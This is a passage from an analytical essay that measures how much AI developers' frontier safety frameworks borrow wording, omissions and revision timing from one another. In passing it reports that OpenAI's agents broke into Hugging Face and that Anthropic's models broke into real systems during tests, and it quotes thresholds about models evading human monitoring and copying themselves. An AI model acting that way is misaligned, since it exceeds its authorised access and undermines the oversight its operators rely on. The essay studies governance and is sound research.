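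Some of the later banks had reasons besides imitation. In 1996 Janet Yellen, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued for about 2% because a little inflation lets employers reduce real wages without cutting anyone's pay. In a 2014 speech, Haruhiko Kuroda, then governor of the Bank of Japan, defended the target by citing the bias in price indices, the need for room to cut interest rates in a recession, and the adoption of 2% as a global standard. The first two reasons concern the merits of the number, but the third would apply equally well to 3% if other countries had settled on that.

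Economic research supports a low positive inflation target, and 2% is within the range that economists can defend, but the research doesn't single out that number. A commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated in 1996 that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, so a measured rate of zero would mean that prices were actually falling. After interest rates fell to nearly zero in the financial crisis, Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and two colleagues asked in 2010 whether 4% would be safer. In 2012 the economists Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Wieland calculated that the best rate was usually below 2%, even allowing for the risk of interest rates falling to nearly zero.

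The other case is the one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk that American regulators often treat as negligible. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, of the US National Cancer Institute, proposed treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety" when testing chemicals, and noted that other arbitrary definitions were possible. The Food and Drug Administration proposed their figure in 1973 for residues of livestock drugs in food, then relaxed it to 1 in a million in its 1977 rule. The Environmental Protection Agency later made 1 in a million the starting point for cleaning up toxic waste sites, though it accepts risks of up to 1 in 10,000. Kathryn Kelly, a toxicologist who traced the history in 1991, concluded that the number began as an arbitrary screening level and became a definition of acceptable risk.

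No later study has justified that number, and it is hard to see how one could. About two in five Americans develop cancer at some point, so an extra risk of one in a million would mean 400,001 cases per million people instead of 400,000, a difference no survey could detect. Scientists can estimate the dose that produces such a risk, with a lot of uncertainty, but how much risk to accept is a choice about values. Inflation targets are different because economists can at least model what a higher or lower one would do to jobs and prices.

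California's figure is more like the cancer number. Legislators set it at 50 people to define which risks a company must plan for, and it is not a finding that 49 deaths are tolerable.

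## Copied phrasing

A safety framework contains few numbers but thousands of words, so there are many more chances to find a match in its wording. Researchers in several fields measure text reuse, meaning how much of one document reappears in another, but nobody seems to have published such a measurement for safety frameworks. METR comes closest with reports that set excerpts from different companies side by side, but it doesn't calculate how much they overlap.

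### How researchers measure text reuse

The simplest measure splits each document into overlapping sequences of words, for example three at a time, and calculates what share of the later document's sequences also occur in the earlier one. Short sequences catch lightly edited copying, but they also match ordinary phrases like "the ability to". Sequences of eight words rarely match by chance, but they would miss copied text completely if someone had changed every eighth word.

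Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks if it gives meaningful uplift to a fairly unskilled attacker, for instance through "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains or developing complex malware". (A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit chain uses several flaws in succession.) Four months earlier, Anthropic had written of "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware", in a passage that METR reprinted.

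Microsoft's sentence has 46 words, counting each part of a hyphenated word as one, and so 44 three-word sequences. Eight of them, or 18%, also occur in Anthropic's sentence. None occurs in the cyber thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then, or in Amazon's from the same month. The overlap with Anthropic's sentence falls to 2 of 42, or 5%, for five-word sequences.

Local alignment works better on edited text. Biologists developed it to compare molecules such as proteins, and it finds the best-matching stretches of two texts even if some words within them differ. An analyst might give two points for each matching word and subtract one for each word replaced, added or left out. The best alignment of Anthropic's and Microsoft's sentences then has 14 matching words and a score of 21. It begins at "destructive cyber attacks, including", which both sentences contain, and continues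 past the point where Anthropic has "but not limited to" and Microsoft has "on critical infrastructure, for example, through". That difference takes off six points, but the matches on either side add more.

Analysts also try to remove stock phrases, which people use without copying anyone. "Zero-day exploit" is standard vocabulary, and "destructive cyber attacks" probably is too. Without those two phrases and "cyber attacks including", the overlap between Microsoft and Anthropic drops to 5 sequences out of 41, or 12%. The list of stock phrases should come from other writing on the subject, such as security manuals, because removing every phrase that several frameworks share would delete the evidence of copying where copying was most widespread.

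### What they have found elsewhere

Forster, Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *Commonality in Codes of Ethics*, compared the ethics codes of S&P 500 companies and a sample of smaller firms. Although the US securities regulator expected codes to vary between companies, they found many shared sentences and a few codes that were essentially identical. They accepted that legal passages often have to repeat one another, but argued that statements of a company's values should be more original. They also thought the pattern was consistent with pressure on smaller firms to conform.

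Trade agreements contain much more copying. Allee and Elsig (2019) compared several hundred of them in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* Most copied the majority of their content word for word from an earlier agreement. At least a hundred copied 80% or more from a single earlier agreement, and many of those copied 95% or more. Copying was most common among governments with little capacity to draft their own text and among powerful governments that wanted to spread their preferred rules.

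*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) applied local alignment to bills in the US Congress and traced parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, to other bills that had never become law. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found more than 10,000 state bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law. Two legislators may introduce identical bills without having read each other's, because an outside group gave both the same text.

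These results make borrowing in safety frameworks unsurprising, because a small company that must publish a framework by a deadline is in much the same position as a government with few trade lawyers. But even wholesale copying doesn't prove that nobody judged the content. A government that copies 95% of a treaty is still bound by it and may have thought hard about whether to sign.

### Microsoft and three earlier frameworks

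Microsoft's framework has wording in common with those of three other developers. These are the closest matches among its thresholds:

| Microsoft's threshold | Earlier text | Longest run of shared words | Shared three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | Anthropic, October 2024 | "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" (6 words) | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| Cyber, Critical | OpenAI, December 2023 | "against hardened targets" (3 words) | 1 of 35 (3%) |
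| CBRN, Critical | OpenAI, December 2023 | "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat" (7 words) | 7 of 32 (22%) |
| Autonomy, Critical | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" (13 words) | 11 of 18 (61%) |

The passages are in the table because they looked alike, so the percentages don't measure the overlap between whole documents, which must be far lower. The copying in trade agreements is much more extensive than anything here.

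The thirteen-word match is the strongest evidence of a connection, because two people writing separately would almost never produce it. Google DeepMind (2024) used the words for its higher threshold on AI research, adding that a model that reached it could enable "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities", but Microsoft ended the sentence with "majorly accelerating AI R&D". Both documents also mention high-trust developer environments with hardened, "tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging". That phrase is weaker evidence because both companies refer to RAND's work on securing models and could have found it there.

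OpenAI's framework resembles Microsoft's in structure as well as wording. In OpenAI's 2023 version, a model was High if it let an expert develop a novel threat and Critical if the threat was "highly dangerous". Each level also had an alternative condition about less skilled people. Microsoft has the same two steps for experts and the same kind of alternative at each level. The seven shared words make a coincidence unlikely, although either company could have thought of putting very dangerous threats above ordinary ones.

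The wording of the cyberattack thresholds matches much less closely. OpenAI's Critical level covered a model that could "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Microsoft's covers one that enables a well-resourced expert to "develop and execute novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". The two sentences share only one three-word sequence, and their local alignment score is 7, a third of the score for Anthropic and Microsoft. "Hardened targets" is also a common phrase in security. Yet both thresholds begin with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and then offer novel strategies as the alternative. A reader would suspect a paraphrase from this shared structure, even though the sentences have little wording in common.

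In all four cases the other company published first, by four to fourteen months. Microsoft credited "internal and external experts" with helping it choose which capabilities to track, but named none of the three companies. Given the dates, those companies can't have taken the wording from Microsoft's published framework, but that doesn't show that Microsoft took it from theirs. Microsoft and OpenAI had been running a joint board to review model releases since before either had a framework, so both could have drawn on an internal document they wrote together.

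Microsoft's Critical level for CBRN includes a model that "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled actor, and the EU Code of Practice refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Both could have echoed President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" in October 2023. Someone who compared only the two later documents might conclude that the Code's drafters had followed Microsoft, since Microsoft published five months before the Code was final.

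Some of Microsoft's thresholds show no obvious borrowing. Its two lower levels for autonomy depend on how long a software task takes a human, less than an hour for Low and a few hours for Medium, and the corresponding levels of OpenAI's 2023 framework contain nothing similar. The borrowed wording is mostly at the levels that require further review before release. This may be because Microsoft could describe the lower levels by looking at existing models, whereas nobody had seen a model at the highest ones. That would fit DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis that organisations imitate more when they are uncertain, although four passages are too few to test it.

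### Magic and Anthropic

Sometimes the order of publication isn't clear. Magic's threshold for AI research covers a model that "facilitates a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic's, which shares seven consecutive words with Magic's, covers "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

The dates suggest that Anthropic copied Magic, the smaller company. METR had already linked to Magic's policy in August 2024, and Anthropic introduced its wording that October. If Magic's policy contained the phrase from the start, Magic used it first. But Magic could have added the phrase later, because its policy is a web page that it can edit at any time, and METR's quotation of the sentence comes from a later report. An archived copy of the page from before October 2024 would show which company used the phrase first.

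The measured overlap also depends on which company wrote first, because it is the share of the later sentence's three-word sequences that also appear in the earlier one. Anthropic's sentence has ten such sequences, five of which are in Magic's, so the overlap is 50% if Anthropic wrote later. Magic's sentence has 20 because it also covers models that can replace senior researchers, so the overlap is 25% if Magic wrote later. An analyst who gets the order wrong will therefore misidentify the copier and report the wrong percentage.

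Part of the phrase is technical vocabulary that neither company invented. OpenAI's 2023 framework required new tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubled, and Google DeepMind used the same term in May 2024. The rest, "dramatic acceleration in the rate of", is unusual enough to suggest a connection, but it could have come from someone who advised both companies.

The similar wording is also weak evidence that Anthropic and Magic agree on when to act, because neither sentence specifies how large an acceleration is "dramatic". Anthropic has since defined it as double the expected rate of progress, while Magic's wording, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has no figure.

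### Wording taken from the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 contains far more copied text than any of these examples. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's SB 53 and the EU Code, so the company had good reason to keep close to their wording.

The Code's appendix defines CBRN risk, in part, as "Risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents." OpenAI changed "from" to "of" and replaced the Code's next words, "This includes", with "such as by". The remaining 30 words are identical. Of the 43 three-word sequences in OpenAI's definition, 36 (84%) come from the Code. The figure for its definition of cyber risk is also 84% (38 of 45), with 32 identical words in a row.

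METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any developer may use freely, has the same CBRN definition as the Code. OpenAI's definition therefore overlaps with METR's by 84% too, even though OpenAI and METR could each have written theirs without seeing the other's. So although a match this close would normally suggest that one company had copied another, identical definitions from two signatories wouldn't show that either had read the other's framework. The same is true of the shared figure of 50 deaths.

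OpenAI probably worked from the Code itself rather than METR's template. The Code's definition of cyber risk ends with a list of techniques, such as automated vulnerability discovery and attack scaling. OpenAI's definition includes this list, but the template omits it.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines two legal texts. It begins with the Code's words about being unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and ends with SB 53's description of conduct that would be a crime of "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. A later passage shortens the Code's list of causes and names self-improvement twice, once by itself and once as "autonomous self-improvement". The Code lists self-improvement and, several items later, autonomously creating or improving AI models, so the repetition looks like a result of condensing that list.

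All this copied wording defines categories of risk, while the thresholds in the same document mostly come from OpenAI. The document's highest cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold from OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The Code lets each company decide what its tiers contain.

Loss of control is the exception, because OpenAI had no earlier thresholds for this category as a whole and had to write new ones. A model reaches OpenAI's highest tier if it has enough "situational awareness and stealth" that monitoring it "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has a level for models with enough "situational awareness and stealth" that, even with monitoring, "we cannot detect or rule out" their undermining human control. Four of the 24 three-word sequences in OpenAI's sentence, or 17%,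 also appear in Google DeepMind's, about the same share as between Microsoft and Anthropic.

OpenAI needed tiers for loss of control because of the Code, but the Code doesn't contain these phrases. OpenAI may have taken them from Google DeepMind or from research on deceptive models that both companies had read. An analyst would miss this match by dismissing the whole document as compliance, and might overlook it among the much longer matches with the Code if they didn't remove the legal wording first.

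### Borrowed words and borrowed judgments

A company that almost certainly used another's text may still have made its own judgment about the threshold. Anthropic's passage about zero-day exploit chains was part of its discussion of cyber operations, which it had listed as something to investigate, not as a threshold. It wrote that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary. Microsoft used similar words to describe a level at which it would require stronger safeguards. It also had to decide who the attacker was, since Anthropic hadn't specified one. Microsoft can't have borrowed Anthropic's judgment about where the threshold should be, because Anthropic hadn't made one. The companies still differed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the category and Microsoft published a new version with its cyber thresholds unchanged.

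The case of AI research is less favourable to Microsoft, because Google DeepMind's sentence was already a threshold. Microsoft's version covers nearly the same ability. Microsoft gives no reason for the choice in its framework, whereas Google DeepMind had explained that a model this capable could quickly give anyone with enough computing power more dangerous abilities. Microsoft may have found that explanation convincing, or its staff may have needed a Critical level and used one that already existed. The same thirteen words would appear in either case. By December 2025, Google DeepMind had replaced the sentence with one about automating the work of any team of its own researchers, at comparable cost. Microsoft was still using the 2024 wording two months later.

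Microsoft's mixture of sources is slight evidence of some judgment. A company that only wanted a respectable document could have adapted a single rival's framework. Combining three suggests that someone read them all and preferred different companies' wording for different dangers. But those preferences could have been about style, and a committee could produce the same mixture if each member drafted a different part.

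Paraphrase causes the opposite problem, because a company can adopt a rival's threshold without keeping any of its words. Even small edits can hide most of the overlap, as Microsoft's 2026 framework shows. The new version added loss of control, and the change log presents the update as a response to the EU Code and American state laws, so there is little doubt where the wording came from. The Code mentions the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Microsoft describes a model that can no longer be "reliably directed, modified, or shut down". Because the verb endings differ, the only three-word sequence the two phrases share is "or shut down". Software can correct for this by reducing words to their roots, but that wouldn't help if a drafter had asked a language model to express the same threshold in entirely new words.

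Analysts can catch more paraphrases by comparing meaning instead of words. But two companies that reached the same view independently would also publish thresholds with the same meaning, so a measure loose enough to find every paraphrase would count their agreement as copying.

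## Shared omissions

A company can reword a rival's threshold completely, but rewording it doesn't restore what the rival left out. Two frameworks that omit the same danger might therefore be related even if they share no wording. Safety frameworks have no original to check for missing content, so an analyst has to estimate what a company would have included if it had assessed the risks independently. A shared omission suggests copying only if an independent assessment would probably have included the missing danger.

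Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company copying a rival's list of dangers has a 95% chance of repeating an omission. If 80% of companies working separately would list the omitted danger, only 20% would omit it too, so a shared omission is 4.75 times as likely if the company copied as if it worked separately. If only 10% would list it, a shared omission is less than 1.1 times as likely if the company copied. Listing a danger the rival omitted is 16 times as likely if the company worked separately in the first case, and twice as likely in the second.

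Companies often leave out the same thing for ordinary reasons. The tests may cost too much, nobody may know how to measure the danger, or the law or pledge behind the framework may not require it.

### Which dangers the frameworks cover

The December 2025 listing by METR gives these totals for all twelve frameworks:

| Danger | Frameworks that list it |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 (all but Cohere's) |
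| Cyberattacks | 10 (all but Naver's and Cohere's, though Cohere's includes malware) |
| Automated AI research | 6 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI) |
| Loss of control or misaligned models | 3 (Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI) |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 (Google DeepMind, Nvidia) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (Cohere, Nvidia) |
| Models that copy themselves | 1 (Magic) |
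| Child sexual exploitation | 1 (Cohere) |

The frameworks' scope explains why they omit discrimination and child sexual exploitation. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are to set thresholds for severe risks. Most companies take this to mean catastrophes and deal with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Nearly every company would leave these categories out of a framework about catastrophe, whether or not it had read a rival's.

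Models that copy themselves are a harder case, because three companies once had thresholds for this ability and gave them up. Anthropic replaced its threshold in October 2024 with a checkpoint that only prompts further testing, because it decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for removing its threshold. OpenAI gave a different reason, that self-copying doesn't yet meet its criteria, and moved it to a list of research areas along with nuclear and radiological weapons and models that deliberately underperform on tests. The similar reasons at Anthropic and Google DeepMind could come from agreement or borrowing, but OpenAI didn't borrow its explanation from them.

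The omission of persuasion is the most puzzling. Researchers usually include manipulation when they list the main risks of chatbots, so a company that started from their lists would have had to decide to leave it out.

### Gaps that nearly every framework shares

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed record of what the frameworks lack. In it, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice, and could score 100% if it described the practice in exemplary detail. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and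 governance.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.)

Scores may be low everywhere partly because the criteria are demanding. The researchers call them aspirational, and a small safety team writing its first framework may never have seen a nuclear operator's risk manual. The researchers also scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks. Anthropic had published research in 2022 on searching its models for unexpected harms, but the company got no credit for it because its policy didn't mention the practice.

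All twelve companies scored 0% for stating the risk they would accept as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage. Companies' reluctance to publish the probability of mass death they find acceptable is a likelier explanation than the difficulty of measuring such risks. Measurement is hard, and Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce a number for biology when they tried, but a company could set a limit without being able to check whether it had kept to it. Each company would have been reluctant even without reading the others' frameworks, so this gap is almost useless as evidence of copying.

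All twelve companies also scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. Expense and difficulty are poor excuses, since the promise takes little money and no measurement. But every company has the same reason to want control over what outsiders publish about its models, and that would produce the gap without any copying. Anthropic mostly closed this gap in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment. Outside reviewers of its risk reports must protect confidential information but "will not be restricted in what they can publish" beyond that, and may criticise Anthropic. This shows that a developer could make such a promise, which makes the other companies' silence look more like a choice.

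The search for unknown risks is the omission most likely to have been copied. Nine companies scored 0% for committing to look for kinds of danger they hadn't already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. A company judging independently could easily have included this commitment, because it can promise to search without knowing what it will find, and it could begin with a literature review. OpenAI included it in 2023, with a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk", then dropped it in 2025.

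Even this gap is narrower than the scores suggest. SaferAI scored the search for new risks before release separately from the search after release. Meta got 0% on the first. On the second, it got 63% because it holds periodic workshops with experts to identify new threats, while OpenAI got 10%. So OpenAI borrowed Meta's criteria for deciding which risks to include but didn't commit to anything like Meta's process for finding new ones.

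The SaferAI researchers suggest that some gaps exist because nobody has worked out a method yet, and others because companies haven't adopted existing methods. Internal audit, in which staff outside the chain of command check that a company follows its own procedures, has a long history in banking and aviation. Yet seven frameworks scored 0% on it, including those of Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft, which put its framework under its existing internal audit, scored highest at 50%. A large company that started from its own risk procedures would probably have mentioned its auditors, as Microsoft did. One that left them out may have followed the outline of the earliest frameworks, which young companies wrote, or its AI researchers may have written the document without speaking to the audit department.

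### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's 2023 framework had thresholds for persuasion, which rival frameworks lacked. A model reached the highest threshold if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on labelling where content comes from. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

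OpenAI did not explain which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The blogger thezvi concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it could only be the requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". The post objects that a harm people could undo in theory may be permanent in practice if the model has convinced them not to undo it.

OpenAI took that requirement from Meta, whose framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion may have been less independent than it appears. But OpenAI didn't copy Meta's whole list, because it kept a category for AI that improves itself.

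Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, probably causing severe harm. They said the threshold built on Google DeepMind's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

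They didn't mention the EU Code of Practice, which had become final that July with harmful manipulation on its list of default risks. The Code may well have influenced the decision, but it can't be the whole explanation, since METR's listing that December showed the category in only one other framework, Nvidia's, which has no thresholds. OpenAI hasn't put persuasion back in its main framework, and its compliance document defines tiers for the Code's other three risks.

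### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation", as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted at the time. The policy in force in May 2025 described the worrying abilities but called the threshold and safeguards "not clear at present", in a passage that Anterola and colleagues reprint. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 "without resolving the deferral", as they put it. Its introduction gives no specific reason, only a general wish to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons but none for cyberattacks.

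A company that only wanted to match its rivals would have had no need to defer setting a cyber threshold, as Anthropic did. OpenAI had published cyber thresholds in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, and Anthropic could have quickly adapted either. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 30% of companies that examined the question themselves would decide they weren't ready to set a threshold, compared with 10% of companies that wanted to match their rivals. Anthropic's deferral would then be three times as likely under separate judgment as under imitation. METR's listing obscures the deferral by counting cyber operations among the dangers Anthropic covered in 2025, although Anthropic had only promised to investigate them.

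Anthropic also seems to take hacking seriously despite the gap. When it launched a programme to help defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the work so far hadn't reduced cyber risk enough. In November it delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Sociologists warn that a company's published rules may be stricter than its practice. Anthropic seems to have done the reverse on cyberattacks, so an analyst who compared only the frameworks would conclude that it worried about hacking much less than OpenAI did.

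### Why a departure says more than another match

A company that copies for legitimacy has little to gain by leaving out a category its rivals include, because regulators and journalists will ask why. A company that defers to its rivals' judgment will also follow them unless its own evidence is strong. The third company in the cascade described earlier would have rejected the threshold only if its research was right more than about 75% of the time. Outsiders could therefore have learned something about its evidence from a refusal, which they could not learn from its adoption.

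Stated reasons make a departure more informative because outsiders can test them, for example by checking whether OpenAI applies its five criteria consistently. Such reasons are rare. In SaferAI's study, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left out particular risks. Cohere did explain that it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves because studies of these dangers were immature and often lacked clear theories of how the harm would happen. Cohere also had the lowest overall score of the twelve companies. Because such a scorecard measures how close a framework is to a standard, a company that thought hard and disagreed with the standard could score badly.

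A sceptic would reply that companies also depart from their rivals when it benefits them. OpenAI's main product is a chatbot, and its 2023 rules would have barred it from releasing a model that remained at High risk for persuasion. Without a cyber threshold, Anthropic can decide case by case how to handle models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. Cohere avoids the cost of tests.

A company that departs out of self-interest has still made its own decision, so this reply doesn't support the idea that these companies were herding. But a self-interested departure is weaker evidence about risk. Suppose a company would drop an inconvenient category 70% of the time if the danger were overstated and 60% of the time if it were real. Dropping it would then multiply the odds that the danger is overstated by less than 1.2.

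Additions are harder to explain by self-interest, since a new threshold gives a company one more reason to hold back a model. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation is the clearest example, though European regulators may have wanted it. It may also restrict the company little, because a model crosses it only if Google DeepMind itself expects additional harm "at severe scale".

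## Revisions that follow another developer's

A developer whose framework differs from its rivals' can later revise it to match theirs. But if Anthropic gives up a threshold and Google DeepMind does the same four months later, Google DeepMind is not necessarily following Anthropic. Developers revise their frameworks often, and some of the causes, such as a new law or a better model, affect several companies at once.

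### The versions so far

The table lists every version that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since September 2023, along with some other developers' frameworks.

| Date | Developer and version | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Any substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse; models that can copy themselves |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI (beta) | CBRN, cyber, persuasion and autonomy, with four levels each |
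| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Biology, cyber, AI research and self-copying |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and AI research; reduces self-copying to a checkpoint |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Removes self-copying |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | First frameworks (xAI's a draft, Cohere's without capability thresholds) |
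| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds help for state weapons programmes; splits AI research into two levels |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Removes persuasion; cuts four levels to two |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | No change |
| August 2025 | xAI | Numerical limits on model behaviour |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Adds loss of control |
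| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops radiological and nuclear weapons and the deferred cyber category; adds sabotage by AI; merges the two AI research levels |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clarifies AI research |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Uses expected harm "at severe scale" as the trigger for misuse |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | No change |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Rewrites novel weapons |
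| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's compliance document | Adds tiers for loss of control |
| June 2026 | xAI | No numerical criteria |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revises AI research again |

Anthropic's version 3.4 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 still seem to be the latest as of early December 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its 2025 Preparedness Framework but hasn't published a successor. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra seemed close to the Critical cyber threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the existing framework dates from 2023. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another, unfinished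 framework for the safety documentation that should precede each large training run.

Many of Anthropic's changes have causes inside the company. It issued version 3.1 partly because readers had pointed out that its wording on AI research could mean either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Two weeks before version 3.0, it reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. Version 3.0 then kept only the higher one. A sceptic could say Anthropic removed a threshold its models were about to cross. Either way, the state of Anthropic's own models explains the timing better than anything a rival had done.

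### Who moved whom

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all gave up their thresholds for self-copying between October 2024 and April 2025, in that order. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, or each company may have decided independently.

The joint movement can't settle this because of what Charles Manski called the reflection problem. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), he considered a researcher who sees that people in the same group behave alike and wants to know whether the group influences its members. The members might also behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face the same conditions. Manski compared the researcher to someone who watches a person and a mirror image move together and can't tell which one causes the other's movements without knowing something about mirrors.

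An outsider who sees only that two companies weakened their safeguards by the same amount can't tell a strong common cause from a weak one that the companies amplified by following each other. Suppose two rivals each weaken their safeguards by 10 points on some scale. If neither responds to the other, a shared pressure worth 10 points, perhaps from investors, would explain it. If each matches half of its rival's change, a shared pressure of 5 points is enough, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. If each matches nine-tenths, 1 point is enough.

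Publication dates are weak evidence of who influenced whom. The document Google DeepMind published in February 2025 can't have influenced Anthropic's October 2024 policy. But Google DeepMind could have told Anthropic about its plans earlier, or reached the same conclusion and taken longer to publish it.

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) shows that similar governments can adopt a policy one after another without learning from each other. Political scientists had often treated such sequences as evidence that policies spread between governments. In the paper's model, each government chooses between policies without knowing how well they will work, and can choose again after seeing some results. In one version governments learn only from their own experience, and in another they also learn from one another's. Much of what scholars had accepted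 as evidence of diffusion appears in both versions. A government disappointed with its old policy will try something new whether or not its neighbour has, so adoptions accumulate over time among governments with similar aims.

The two versions of the model also differ in testable ways. Governments that can learn from one another have a reason to wait while another government tries a policy, and they should copy successes more readily than failures. For safety frameworks, the nearest thing to a published result is Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that its thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade others. A rival learning from Anthropic's experience might have made its own thresholds more exact. The compliance document OpenAI published three months later kept its biological threshold for novices and still did not specify how much help was "meaningful". That is slight evidence against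 learning, though OpenAI may have disagreed with Anthropic about the problem.

An event that affected only one company would be the best way to avoid the reflection problem. If that company changed its thresholds and its rivals then changed theirs, the event couldn't have directly caused the rivals' changes. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly fit this description. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. If Anthropic now adopts a cyber threshold, it could be following OpenAI or responding to its own incident.

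### How often revisions coincide by chance

Two companies that revise their frameworks often will sometimes do so at about the same time by chance. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and each revises its framework at random, independently of the others, about once every eight months. (Google DeepMind's three revisions came after gaps of about nine, seven and seven months.) Together the rivals average 0.75 revisions in any two months, so the chance that none of them revises in that time is exp(−0.75), or 47%. There is therefore a 53% chance that at least one rival will revise in the two months after a given event, even if all three ignore it.

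Even if rivals following a developer were certain to revise within two months of its own revision, seeing a rival revise in that time would favour following over chance by only 1.9 to 1. An analyst who also counted revisions in the two months before the developer's would find at least one by chance 78% of the time.

A company that revises its policy often will look influential, because rivals' revisions will often follow its own by chance. Allowing for overlap, the two-month periods after Anthropic's eight revisions cover about twelve months. At the same random rate, three rivals would produce an average of 4.5 revisions in those months even if they ignored Anthropic's policy. For example, OpenAI published the second version of its framework 15 days after Anthropic's version 2.1. Anthropic had just divided one of its thresholds into two levels, while OpenAI reduced its levels from four to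 two. OpenAI is very unlikely to have been following a change that went the other way, and 15 days is a short time in which to redesign a framework.

Coincidence is less likely when a rival makes the same specific change. If one revision in ten would add a particular kind of clause (an invented figure), the chance that any of the three rivals adds it within two months is only 7%. So an analyst should ask how often a company would have made that change anyway, which can't be worked out from the dates of other revisions.

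The 53% figure also assumes random timing. Companies revise before deadlines and after incidents, so it understates how common coincidences are at those times.

### The Paris deadline

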